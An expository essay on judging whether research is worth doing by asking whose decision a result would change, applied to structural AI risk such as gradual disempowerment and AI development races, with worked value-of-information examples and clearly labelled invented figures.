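# The addressee test and use-inspired design in structural AI risk research

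## What the test asks, and why structural AI risk is a hard case

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often hope that someone in government or industry will act on their findings. Before starting a study, they can apply the addressee test by asking, for each possible result, which decision-maker would choose differently because of it. If the answer is nobody, they redesign or abandon the study. The addressee is the person or body whose choice the researcher wants to inform. The practice has several names. Market researchers call it backward research, and programme evaluators call it simulating use. Decision theorists calculate a value of information, the expected gain from being able to choose after seeing a result instead of before.

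The test saves effort, but a researcher who applies it rigidly will reject much foundational inquiry. This work supplies concepts, models or measurements before any particular decision needs them, so it often has no decision-maker waiting for it. The problem is acute for structural AI risk, which is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and environments, even without misuse or malfunction. It can be hard to say whose choice would make a difference to such harm.

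### The procedure

The test fits on a single sheet of paper.

1. Name the actor, the choice the actor faces, the options open to the actor, and the date by which the actor must choose.
2. List the results the study could return, including the dull and unwelcome ones.
3. Beside each result, write what the actor would then do.
4. Compare the rows. If every row reads the same, drop the study or redesign it.

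The date matters because a result that arrives after the choice cannot change it, and the options matter because a finding in favour of something the actor would never do will not change the choice either.

*Beginning at the End* (2017), a worksheet from the Center for Advanced Hindsight, a behavioural science centre at Duke University, gives a filled-in example. The actor is a company whose app connects people to retirement savings accounts. Its users have opened accounts but are not putting money in every month. The company is considering daily reminders and "social accountability", in which the app notifies friends and family when a user saves. It plans to test both against the current app for one month, and it decides in advance that a remedy is worth building only if it raises savings by at least 10% more than the current app does.

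| Result after one month | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| One remedy clears the 10% bar and beats the other | Build that remedy into the app |
| The current app beats both remedies | Build neither |
| The better remedy beats the current app by less than 10% | Build neither, if the company keeps to its bar |
| Both remedies clear the bar and neither beats the other | No entry |

The rows differ, so the experiment is worth running. The worked example also lacks an instruction for a tie between two successful remedies. Deciding this beforehand could take the company a minute and might prevent weeks of argument afterwards.

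A study can also fail the test because of facts already on file. Weaver (2006), writing on market research, describes a national insurance company in the medical field that wanted more sales. Its managers asked for a survey to track customer satisfaction, planning to win new clients through a reputation for service. Existing data showed that the company already held most of the market. Most of its "lost" customers were medical professionals who had left the business for a while, and most of its "new" customers were the same people reopening. So neither a high nor a low satisfaction score would have helped the managers much in finding new clients.

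How much the test excludes depends on who may count as an addressee. Under the strict form, a study passes only if at least one possible result would change a known choice facing a named actor. The savings experiment passes easily. Under the wide form, the addressee may also be a collective body, later researchers, or an institution that does not yet exist, provided the researcher states the route. A route is the series of steps from the finding to somebody's eventual choice, described clearly enough that a sceptic can dispute each one. Without that condition the wide form would exclude almost nothing, since nearly any study might one day help a later researcher. Much of what the wide form admits resembles what the political scientist Donald Stokes named use-inspired basic research, which seeks fundamental understanding and takes its direction from a practical need.

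### Where the procedure comes from

Alan Andreasen, a marketing professor, published the best-known version, "Backward Market Research", in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. Companies typically begin with a problem and commission research to reduce what Andreasen called a "broad area of ignorance". He advised them to begin with the decision instead. Meleney and Holzwarth simplify the method in *Beginning at the End*, an article for start-up founders that accompanies the Duke worksheet. Before any data exist, the company commits to what it will decide under every possible outcome and how it will carry out that decision. Those commitments then determine which data to collect.

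Andreasen's method even includes drafting the final report before the research begins. *Why Is the Backward Research Method So Effective?*, a post on the website of the consultancy The Decision Lab, describes the case of a bank manager whose branch is attracting fewer new customers than forecast. Ordinarily, a researcher would list possible causes, interview customers and staff, and deliver a glossy report that mostly repeats what the manager knew. In the backward method, the manager and researcher first draw up the empty tables and blank charts that the report will contain. They discuss what share of customers would have to like a referral scheme before the manager would launch one. They also establish that she is willing to offer gifts for referrals, and to improve interest rates on new accounts if competitors do so, but not to advertise in local media or change pay and work schedules.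 The researcher therefore drops the staff study and any test of a radio commercial. These discussions may take ten hours, compared with one hour for a kick-off meeting.

The example shows how the method saves money and where it can go wrong. The researcher had first thought of underpaid and disgruntled staff as one possible cause. If that was the real cause, the backward method cancelled the study that would have found it, because the manager had already ruled out the remedy. She might have changed her mind on seeing the evidence. The strict form of the test limits research to the options the addressee will consider at the first meeting, so it excludes studies that could have added to them.

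These two accounts offer little evidence for the method. In the Decision Lab post, a consultant recalls using it dozens of times and succeeding every time, but does not compare those projects with ones planned the ordinary way. Meleney and Holzwarth go further and write that simple exploratory research is certain to fail, but their own example tells against this. Before a company could test whether reminders or social pressure make people save, somebody had to suspect that they might, and such ideas come from research into why people behave as they do. The Decision Lab is more careful. It recommends the backward method for applied research, where success means that someone can act on the findings, and distinguishes this from academic psychology that pursues basic knowledge with no particular problem in view.

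Programme evaluation, the study of whether public and charitable programmes work, separately developed a similar procedure. In the 1970s Michael Quinn Patton and a group of students followed up 20 evaluations of US federal health programmes to learn whether anyone had used them. Patton (2008) recalls in *Intended Uses of Findings* that none of the people they interviewed had thought carefully about use before the findings came in. Patton responded by developing utilization-focused evaluation, which judges an evaluation by whether specific people use it in the ways they intended.

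Patton's *Utilization-Focused Evaluation (U-FE) Checklist* (2002) has twelve parts. Before designing anything, the evaluator recruits "primary intended users", real people with a stake in the programme who are interested, credible, and available throughout. The evaluator then finds out which decisions and deadlines are coming up. In step eight, the simulation of use, the evaluator fabricates varied findings that the proposed design could plausibly produce and takes the users through interpreting them as if they were real. If the users cannot say what they would do with these findings, the evaluator changes the design or the data to be collected. Finally, before data collection, the users decide explicitly whether to go ahead, given the likely costs and the uses they now expect.

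Simulation improves on the bare procedure at its weakest point. A researcher who fills in the right-hand column alone is guessing how others will act, and an optimistic researcher will guess that people are listening. Patton has the addressee fill in the column instead. The addressee's response to invented findings is still a forecast, and people may behave differently when real findings embarrass them, but the addressee is better placed than the researcher to make it.

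Patton's version is also more permissive than Andreasen's. The intended uses on the 2002 checklist include generating knowledge, meaning lessons that might apply beyond the programme under study. In *Situation Analysis Conducted Jointly With Primary Intended Users*, Patton (2012) has evaluators ask "What decisions, if any, is the program facing?", where "if any" allows for an evaluation when the programme faces no decision. So the evaluation tradition already contains something like the wide form, except that Patton still wants to involve identifiable people who have agreed that they are seeking general knowledge.

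The practice is current. BetterEvaluation, a website of evaluation methods, reproduces a later seventeen-step version of the checklist in which simulation is step twelve. Utilization-Focused Evaluation's *U-FE 5th Edition Resources* still include material on simulating the use of findings. ECU's *Evaluation utilisation planning checklist* (2026), an internal planning form that cites Patton's, has staff identify upcoming decisions or deadlines that an evaluation must meet to be useful.

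### Three kinds of use

Whether the test picks out useful research depends on what counts as use. Evaluation researchers distinguish three kinds of use, a division that Patton traces to Leviton and Hughes (1981).

- **Instrumental use**: a finding directly informs a specific decision.
- **Conceptual use**: a finding changes how people understand a problem, with no particular decision following from it.
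- **Symbolic use**: people cite research to justify a position they already hold, or to delay action.

A school board makes instrumental use of an evaluation when it stops funding a drug education programme because the evaluation showed no effect on pupils' drug use. Patton's example of conceptual use is an Inter-American Development Bank study of decentralisation in six Latin American countries. The study distinguished real decentralisation from "deconcentration", in which the central government tells citizens they have new powers but keeps control of the money. No bank official had a pending decision that depended on this distinction, but it could inform a lot of later planning.

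The strict form of the test selects for instrumental use. It also screens out some symbolic use in advance, because an official who would cite a favourable result and shelve an unfavourable one would otherwise act the same in both rows. It misses conceptual use, because people's understanding may change a good deal while every entry in the right-hand column stays the same.

There is some evidence that this trade-off is real. Patton reports a 1991 study by Shea, who followed up 332 Canadian programme evaluations and found instrumental use reported in 55% and conceptual use in 65%. Evaluators who had identified specific decision-makers to take responsibility for use reported significantly more instrumental use, which favours the test. But more instrumental use tended to go with less conceptual use. The study relied on reports of use collected afterwards, and these patterns are correlations.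 An evaluator can more easily name a decision-maker when a decision is already pending, so the naming may not have caused the use. Still, the findings give no reason to assume that research planned around a decision will produce new understanding to the same degree.

### Structural AI risk and the single-agent premise

The examples so far involve a company, a bank manager and a school board. Each can change the outcome it cares about by choosing differently. In cases of structural risk, there is often no single actor who can do this.

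The term comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), an article on the law and security website Lawfare. Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that these categories cover only the last step in the causal chain. They argued that technologies also create risk by changing the situations in which people make decisions, even when everyone means well and the systems work as intended. They proposed adding a structural perspective to the other two.

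Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The railways ran on interlocking schedules, so a state had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to turn a crisis among largely defensive powers into a general war. Nobody misused the trains, and they did not break down. The two authors acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered, and they use the example to show what kind of cause they have in mind.

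Existing structures also influence how AI systems behave. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because of two pressures that better sensors would not have removed. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

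The misuse, accident and structural perspectives differ most clearly in the change they lead a policymaker to imagine. Someone concerned with misuse imagines a malicious person with different motives or less access, while someone concerned with accidents imagines a more careful engineer. In both cases, a change in one agent's behaviour could greatly reduce the chance of harm. Under the structural perspective, such a change would in many situations leave the level of risk basically unchanged. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

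This single-agent premise is awkward for anyone applying the strict form, which has the researcher look for exactly one agent whose behaviour would change. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought his country would pursue autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so first and gained an operational advantage from machine speed. A researcher might propose to measure how often such weapons fail, with Work's old department as the addressee. The department would hold back if rivals did, and deploy if rivals deployed and gained an edge, whatever the failure rate, so the strict form rejects the study. Yet the failure rate might matter a great deal to several governments negotiating together, because it would help them judge what they would all avoid by agreeing to abstain. Under the wide form the study could pass, with the negotiating states as a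 collective addressee.

It is just as possible for a study to pass the test without reducing the harm. Suppose an economist measures how much a firm loses by keeping people in charge of its investment decisions. The board would hand those decisions to AI if the loss were heavy and keep its staff if it were light, so the study passes the strict form of the test. But if the loss is heavy and this one board keeps its staff anyway, less scrupulous competitors take its customers, and AI still ends up making the sector's investment decisions.

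The premise has limits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it holds in "many situations", and they support this with illustrations, not a count. Their Uber case is mixed. A chief executive who had not threatened the unit, or a manager who insisted on the brake, might have prevented that death, though the market pressure on every other developer would have remained. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also point out that within one country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the pressures on everybody at once through regulation and liability. The researcher then has a single addressee who makes rules for all the players, and the main obstacle is usually that regulators lack money and expertise. No such authority exists between countries. States would have to build norms or institutions together, which requires a sufficiently shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means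 of monitoring them, and political means to punish violations. Somebody has to produce the definition and the monitoring methods before there is an institution to ask for them.

### Gradual disempowerment

The most developed account of a structural catastrophe is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI gradually replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these systems serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought. Once AI is more competitive in most roles, the systems no longer need people as much, and this also weakens people's ability to steer them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has little reason to care whether its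 citizens are represented. Losses in one system spread to the others, as companies that profit from replacing workers spend their gains on influencing policy and public opinion. Decision-makers who resist these pressures eventually lose their positions to others who do not. The process could become irreversible without any AI system seizing power. The paper's summary states that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it, and that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough.

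The thesis is a forecast and has its critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques how such scenarios explain the path to catastrophe, describes *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts as assuming uninterrupted technological progress. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies AI risks, nonetheless lists gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event behind it.

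Every entry in the first line of the test is hard to fill in for this risk. The actor is hard to name for the reasons already given, and the options are hard to list because nobody has a plan. The date is also uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder scenario, relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy in absolute terms and the economy grows quickly by the usual measures while human influence over it shrinks. A finance minister watching national output in that scenario would see no reason to make a decision this year.

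Structural AI risk research can still have addressees. *Dimensional Characterization* describes a pathway in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses and leaves people unable to afford basic needs. It places much of the risk management downstream, in how societies integrate AI and whether they meet people's economic needs. Ministries of labour and welfare already make such choices on fixed timetables, and a study of which workers lose income first could pass the strict form of the test with one of these ministries as its addressee. The study would inform relief for displaced workers, which is a narrower goal than keeping people in control of the economy.

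For the larger aim, Kulveit and colleagues call for attempts to estimate the degree of disempowerment and for a better understanding of how many agents interact at the scale of a civilisation. Both are foundational inquiry, and no named official is waiting for either answer. An economist who wanted to build such an estimate could still try to state a route: a national statistics office adopts the measure, a parliamentary committee reviews it each year alongside employment and growth, and a fall past some agreed level obliges the government to respond. Readers could question each step, starting with whether any statistics office would adopt the measure. If the economist writes only that the estimate will raise awareness, readers have no step to question, and the proposal fails both the strict and wide forms of the test.

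## Decision theory: when a study is worth doing for someone who must choose

The addressee test gives a yes or no answer that doesn't reflect how likely each result is or how much a changed choice would matter. Decision theorists combine these factors into one number, the value of information, which a researcher can compare with the cost of the study. Most applied work comes from health economics, because public health bodies have to decide both which treatments to pay for and which trials to fund.

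### The two formulas

An actor has a list of possible actions and must pick one without knowing the true state of the world. Write U(a, s) for the payoff from action a in state s, E[ ] for an average weighted by probability, and max for the highest value among the actions on the list. An actor who chooses now can do no better than the action with the highest average payoff. An actor who learned s beforehand would pick the best action for that state every time. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference between these:

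> EVPI = E[ max U(a, s) ] − max E[ U(a, s) ]

In the first term the actor sees the state and then chooses. In the second the actor chooses and then sees the state.

Real studies leave some doubt. If x is the result of a study, and E[ U | x ] is the average payoff once the actor has taken x into account, then the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is:

> EVSI = E[ max E[ U(a, s) | x ] ] − max E[ U(a, s) ]

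The outer average covers all possible results of the study. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, a tutorial for public health modellers, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) subtract the cost of the study from the expected value of sample information (EVSI) and judge the study worthwhile if the difference is positive. The EVSI cannot exceed the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), because no study can do more than remove all uncertainty.

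A study is worth nothing to an actor whose best choice, a*, is the same under every result. The first term of the formula is then the payoff of a* averaged over all the results, which is the ordinary average payoff of a*. Since a* is also the best choice without the study, the second term is the same number and the EVSI is zero, even if the actor ends up much better informed. The EVSI can't be negative for an actor who weighs the evidence correctly and has no rivals, since such an actor can always ignore the result.

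Analysts usually calculate the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) by simulation. In *Value-of-Information Analysis for Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Prioritization*, a set of Duke University slides, Myers, McBroom and colleagues compare two treatments, A and B, whose cure and complication rates for a fatal disease are uncertain. They draw ten possible sets of rates and calculate each treatment's net benefit in each draw, which is the health gain converted into money minus the costs. B averages $4,214 a patient and A averages $4,163, so a doctor choosing now should use B. But A is better in four of the ten draws. A doctor who knew the true rates could choose the better treatment in each draw and would average $4,789, so the EVPI is $575 a patient.

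### An invented example: a ministry that can prepare or wait

A labour ministry has to decide whether to prepare for a fall in labour's share of national income. The figures in this example are made up. The ministry puts the chance of a fall at 0.3. By preparing, it gains 60 if the fall comes and loses 10 if it does not. By waiting, it gets 0 either way.

Preparing is worth 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 10 = 11 on average, so the ministry should prepare. If it knew the future, it would prepare only when a fall was coming, which is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18 on average. Perfect information therefore adds 7.

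Suppose an economist offers a study that is right 80% of the time, whether or not a fall is coming, and a colleague offers a cheaper one that is right 60% of the time.

| Study | Result | Chance of this result | Chance of a fall, given the result | Average payoff from preparing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | Fall | 0.38 | 0.63 | 34.2 | Prepare |
| Right 80% of the time | No fall | 0.62 | 0.10 | −3.2 | Wait |
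| Right 60% of the time | Fall | 0.46 | 0.39 | 17.4 | Prepare |
| Right 60% of the time | No fall | 0.54 | 0.22 | 5.6 | Prepare |

With the 80% study, the ministry prepares after one result and waits after the other. Its average payoff is 0.38 × 34.2 = 13, so the study adds 2. With the 60% study, the ministry should prepare whatever the result, so its average payoff stays at 11 and the study adds 0.

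The ministry gains six times as much from preparing if a fall happens as it loses from preparing if none does, so preparing is the better choice whenever the chance of a fall is above one in seven. A "no fall" result from the weaker study lowers that chance only from 0.30 to 0.22, so the ministry would still prepare. A study of this kind must be right more than 72% of the time to be useful to the ministry.

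The test needs some estimate of how reliable a study is, as well as a list of its possible results. Using only common sense, a researcher filling in the sheet of paper for the 60% study would probably write "prepare" beside one result and "wait" beside the other, and the study would pass the strict form. An official who acted on those entries would lower the ministry's average payoff from 11 to 8.

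The study's value also depends heavily on the probability the ministry starts with. If it had put the chance of a fall at 0.15, preparing would be worth only 0.5 and the ministry would be almost undecided. The 60% study would then add 1.5. The closer someone is to undecided, the weaker a study can be and still help them. Nobody has a well-founded probability for a fall in labour's share caused by AI, so a researcher would have to repeat the calculation for a range of starting probabilities.

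### When the addressee does not follow the result

So far the example has assumed that the ministry always follows the evidence. Suppose instead that it has already announced its programme and hired staff, and that after a "no fall" result it abandons the programme only a quarter of the time. The 80% study then adds a quarter of 2, or 0.5. If the study costs 1, it is worth doing for a ministry that always follows the evidence but not for this one. *Adjusting estimates of the expected value of information for implementation* (Andronis and Barton, 2015) sets out a general framework for making this correction. The quarter is invented, like the other figures, but researchers have run experiments to see how often officials change course.

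A ministry may also fail to act on what it already knows. Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2008), in *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information*, separate this problem from a lack of information by comparing four situations, which combine current or perfect information with current or perfect practice. The value of implementation is the expected gain from getting decision-makers to act on what is already known, measured as the difference between perfect and current practice when the evidence stays the same.

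A variant of the invented ministry agrees that it should prepare but has only an even chance of ever doing so. Its average payoff is 5.5. Getting it to act on the evidence it already has would add 5.5, more than twice what the 80% study adds for a ministry that always acts. An economist with a year to spare would help this ministry more by finding out what is holding it up than by running the study.

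Fenwick and two co-authors applied the framework to three treatments already assessed by the UK's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to provide. Each figure is the most a funder could gain.

| Treatment | Eligible patients treated as the evidence recommended | Perfect information | Perfect implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlistat, for obesity | 50% | £2.0 million | £6.8 million |
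| Zanamivir, for influenza | 0.3% | £5.6 million | £6.6 million |
| Leaving healthy wisdom teeth in place | 20% | £0 | £5.7 million |

In the clearest case, the evidence already showed that removing healthy wisdom teeth as a precaution cost more and did no good, yet 80% of the relevant patients had them out. Another trial would have had no value as information, while a successful campaign to change dental practice could have been worth up to £5.7 million. These estimates come from simplified models that Fenwick and colleagues built to demonstrate the method.

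This case also shows a difference between the addressee test and the value of information. Suppose a new trial would shame some dentists into stopping. The trial would pass the addressee test, which depends on what people would do. It would have no value under the value-of-information formula, because the best choice was never in doubt. Fenwick and colleagues accept that research can change behaviour, but they regard a trial as only one way to do so, and not necessarily a cheap one. A researcher who writes "the minister would finally act" in the right-hand column should ask whether a meeting or a short summary of existing work would have the same effect.

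New evidence can also make practice worse. Fenwick and colleagues give the example of research that strengthens the case that a treatment works. Doctors may then prescribe more of it even though it costs too much for the good it does. If they do, the research as actually used has negative value.

### How health funders use these calculations

The method exists because health funders face serious choices about what to fund. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*, a 2020 paper, puts spending by the ten largest public and philanthropic funders at US$37.1 billion in 2013.

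To set a research budget, analysts scale up a study's value per patient to all the patients it could affect. Meltzer, Hoomans and colleagues (2011) describe how in *Minimal Modeling Approaches to Value of Information Analysis for Health Research*, a report for a US government health research agency. For each future year, they multiply the value per patient by the number of patients, the share of cases in which people will follow the result, the chance that the finding still matters by then, and a discount for distance in time, then add up the years.

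*Priority setting for research in health care* (Philips, Claxton and colleagues, 2006) estimated that perfect information about a group of anti-clotting drugs for heart patients was worth only £43 per episode of treatment. With about 60,000 new patients a year over ten years, this came to £20 million for the UK, the most that the health service should consider spending on further research into the question. The total ranged from £11.5 million to £35.6 million, depending on how long the drugs would stay in use and how much the health service would pay for a year of healthy life.

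When a study has several addressees, its value is the sum of what each gains from it. Meltzer and colleagues point out that the UK has less than 1% of the world's population, so British calculations can greatly understate a finding's value to the world. The hypothetical ministry that follows a contrary result a quarter of the time gains 0.5 from a study that costs 3, so the study is not worth funding alone. If eight countries have ministries in the same position, their combined gain is 4 and the study should go ahead.

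In practice analysts seldom complete the calculation. Thorn, Coast and Andronis (2015), in *Interpretation of the expected value of perfect information and research recommendations*, reviewed 86 applied studies published up to 2010. Only seven reported the expected value of sample information, the number a funder needs to judge a particular trial, and few mentioned what the research would cost. Even so, 66 favoured further research and 13 advised against it. A favourable recommendation became more likely as the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) rose, and was more likely than not above about £1.48 million. Two studies with almost identical EVPIs, £10.7 million and £10.76 million, made opposite recommendations. The one that advised against research had considered that the trial would be expensive and that a patent would probably expire while it was running.

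The gap remained in 2026, when the review *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* found no study in its field that reported the expected value of sample information. Methods for valuing implementation have been used somewhat more. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, a scoping review from 2024, found 16 studies that used the approach of Fenwick and colleagues, more than used any other method. In 2025, *Expected value of implementation of icosapent ethyl in Sweden* used that approach to estimate how much the country would gain from wider use of the drug over five years.

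Funders mostly choose studies by means other than value-of-information analysis. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, report that NICE had promoted and used the method for over a decade, but that the institutions which commission research had taken it up far less. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks*, a 2022 scoping review, found that more than two thirds of the approaches relied on structured discussion among patients, doctors and other interested people, and only a small proportion on calculation. This later evidence does not support Minelli and Baio's view that free software had removed the real barriers.

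Myers and colleagues list some of the reasons. Building the models takes a lot of work, and few people have the skills to do it. Almost 40% of the papers they found came from three research groups. Funders and patients do not know the method, and US law limits the use of cost-effectiveness figures. They also found little published experience of using the method to set research priorities.

Health funders have patient numbers, trial data, an agreed unit for health gains, and often a body like NICE waiting for the answer. Researchers on structural AI risk usually have none of these, so a figure such as "this study is worth £3 million" would be spurious. The reasoning is still useful without exact figures, because the researcher has to write down how sure the actor already is, how reliable the study will be, and what share of actors would follow it.

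### A second invented example: two firms and a regulator

Both formulas have one actor and one set of payoffs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that, with structural risk, a change in one agent's behaviour often makes little difference, which is a reason to examine how the calculation works when several agents' choices interact.

Two competing firms each decide whether to delegate their management decisions to AI. A firm that delegates gains 3, but each delegation also lowers both firms' payoffs by c, perhaps because it shrinks the pool of experienced managers they both rely on. The value of c is either 1 or 2, and nobody knows which.

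| | If c = 1 | If c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm delegates | 0 each | 0 each |
| One firm delegates | 2 for that firm, −1 for the other | 1 for that firm, −2 for the other |
| Both firms delegate | 1 each | −1 each |

A firm improves its own position by 3 − c when it delegates, whatever its competitor does, and this gain is positive in both columns, so both firms delegate. Learning c would not change either firm's choice, so the study is worth nothing to them. It therefore fails the strict form of the test when the test is applied to the firms.

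The study is worthless to the firms but useful to a regulator who can permit or forbid delegation. If the regulator permits it, the firms' total payoff is 2 when c is 1 and −2 when c is 2. If the regulator forbids it, the total is 0. When the two values of c are equally likely, both rules give an average of 0, so the regulator has no reason to prefer either. If the study reveals c, the regulator can permit delegation when c is 1 and forbid it when c is 2. This raises the average to 1, so the study is worth 1 to the regulator.

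The study could be useful to a firm that can ask the regulator for a rule. Both firms would be better off under a ban than when both delegate if c is 2, and worse off if c is 1. The result also depends on both values of c being below 3. If the study found that c was 4, each firm would lose by delegating and would stop without a ban.

Recent models of competition between AI developers have a similar structure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effect of the hazard developers share from two other causes of racing, the discounting of future gains and the contest for the prize, and estimates the size of each. Its estimate of the shared hazard is the closest this literature comes to measuring c. The paper applies its model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement among governments or developers, and to competition policy, where the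 addressee is a rule-maker.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give a reason to think firms can sometimes use such information themselves. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium (a state where no firm gains by changing course alone), and the firms hold back without any regulator. An estimate of the risk could therefore be addressed to the firms if it changed their view of it from low to high, or from high to low.

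In the middle range between the two ends, racing and holding back can each sustain themselves, so the estimate of risk is not enough to predict what the firms will do. Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so information about rivals matters more. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to maintain when firms can hide their internal progress for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

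### When information does harm

An actor without rivals can ignore an unhelpful result, but an actor with rivals cannot make them forget what they know or stop them from reacting to what it knows. The economist Thomas Schelling described a related problem in bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A person can be better off being unable to receive a threat, because an opponent has no reason to threaten someone who cannot hear the threat and give in to it.

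Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, use a simple game to show that the value of a finding can depend on who else receives it. A treasure is hidden in one of two places, and two players each search one place. A player who finds it alone scores 1, and if both find it or both miss it, each scores a half. Without information, each player averages a half. If only one player learns where the treasure is, that player's average rises to three quarters and the other's falls to a quarter. If both learn it, each averages a half again. A researcher who asked each player separately would find two addressees who wanted the study, but publishing it would help neither.

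Published findings can also leave everybody worse off. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everybody, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

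When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same level of safety. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and those have a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model again for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

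| What the teams know | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the danger is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. In the left-hand column, where capability counts for a lot and each team hates to lose, private knowledge (each team knows only its own capability) is more dangerous than none, and public knowledge is more dangerous still. With private knowledge, teams take risks when they are weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. With public knowledge, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often. In the right-hand column, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge but still more dangerous than none.

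Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, think this model exaggerates the danger of openness because the team with the highest score always wins. In their model, two states race for a dangerous military technology, and luck also affects who wins. A setting called decisiveness controls how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. When information is public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high, so openness is usually safer than private knowledge. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves step by step on an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching widely for something that works.

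There is little evidence on how people behave in such races, and some of it fits poorly with both models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the best predictor of an unsafe move was the opponent's previous move. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks when this gave them a chance to catch up, even though doing so was to their own disadvantage. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states that are far behind compete less. If real laggards take more risks instead, publishing the gap between competitors could be more dangerous than that model predicts. The analyses were exploratory, and players in an idealised game may not behave as a company's board or a government would.

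The addressee test therefore has a weakness. A study that measures the capabilities of rival AI developers easily passes the strict form, because each developer would choose differently depending on what it found. In some of these models, their new choices raise the chance of disaster. Researchers who study competitors should also list on the sheet who else will read the result, and work out what happens when all the readers respond at once. They may also be able to choose how much to publish. Mattsson and colleagues show that in some games, revealing part of the truth helps the intended reader when revealing all of it does not.

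### Missing options, missing actors and time

The formulas take the maximum over a list of actions that somebody has to write first. In the invented example, the ministry can prepare or wait. Suppose that an economist who is studying how labour's share falls, with no forecast in mind, notices a third option: the ministry could pass a law now that starts support automatically once the share drops below a set level. Because the help arrives a little late, the scheme is worth only 50 if there is a fall, but it costs nothing otherwise. Its average value is 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is 4 more than preparing. That gain is twice what the 80% study could offer, and it doesn't depend on changing anybody's estimate of the odds.

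No calculation made beforehand would have included that 4, because the scheme was not on the list. The automatic scheme also makes forecasting less valuable, since perfect information now adds only 3 and the 80% study adds 1. A graduate student in operations research, commenting on the LessWrong post *value of information four examples*, says that in choosing a career, listing the options is probably harder than picking among them, and that a person cannot predict the results of research very well before doing it. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete plausible plan for gradual disempowerment, so most of the value of research on it may lie in adding options to the list, though a researcher would be guessing at how large that value is.

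Actors who do not exist yet are easier to include. The regulator in the second invented example gained 1 from learning c. If there is one chance in five that a country will set up such a regulator in time, and an even chance that the finding will still hold, the study is worth 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for that country. These factors correspond to the terms for uptake and durability in the formula of Meltzer and colleagues. A study also loses value quickly when its findings must pass through several steps. The route from a statistics office through a parliamentary committee to a government has three steps. If each has an even chance once the previous one has happened, the study keeps one eighth of its value. That may still be enough if the stakes are large or many countries could use it. Requiring the researcher to put even a rough number on every step makes the wide form of the test stricter.

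Some research does not yet inform any choice that anyone can describe. Jackson and colleagues give the example of an authority that wants to know how many strokes a country would avoid if pollution from transport halved, before anyone has proposed a policy. In their illustration, the answer is between 118 and 806 cases a year. They treat choosing which number to report as the decision, and value new data by how much it narrows the uncertainty. This shows which measurement would help most, which is useful for foundational inquiry. But because the value is expressed as precision, not money or welfare, it cannot show whether the measurement is worth its cost.

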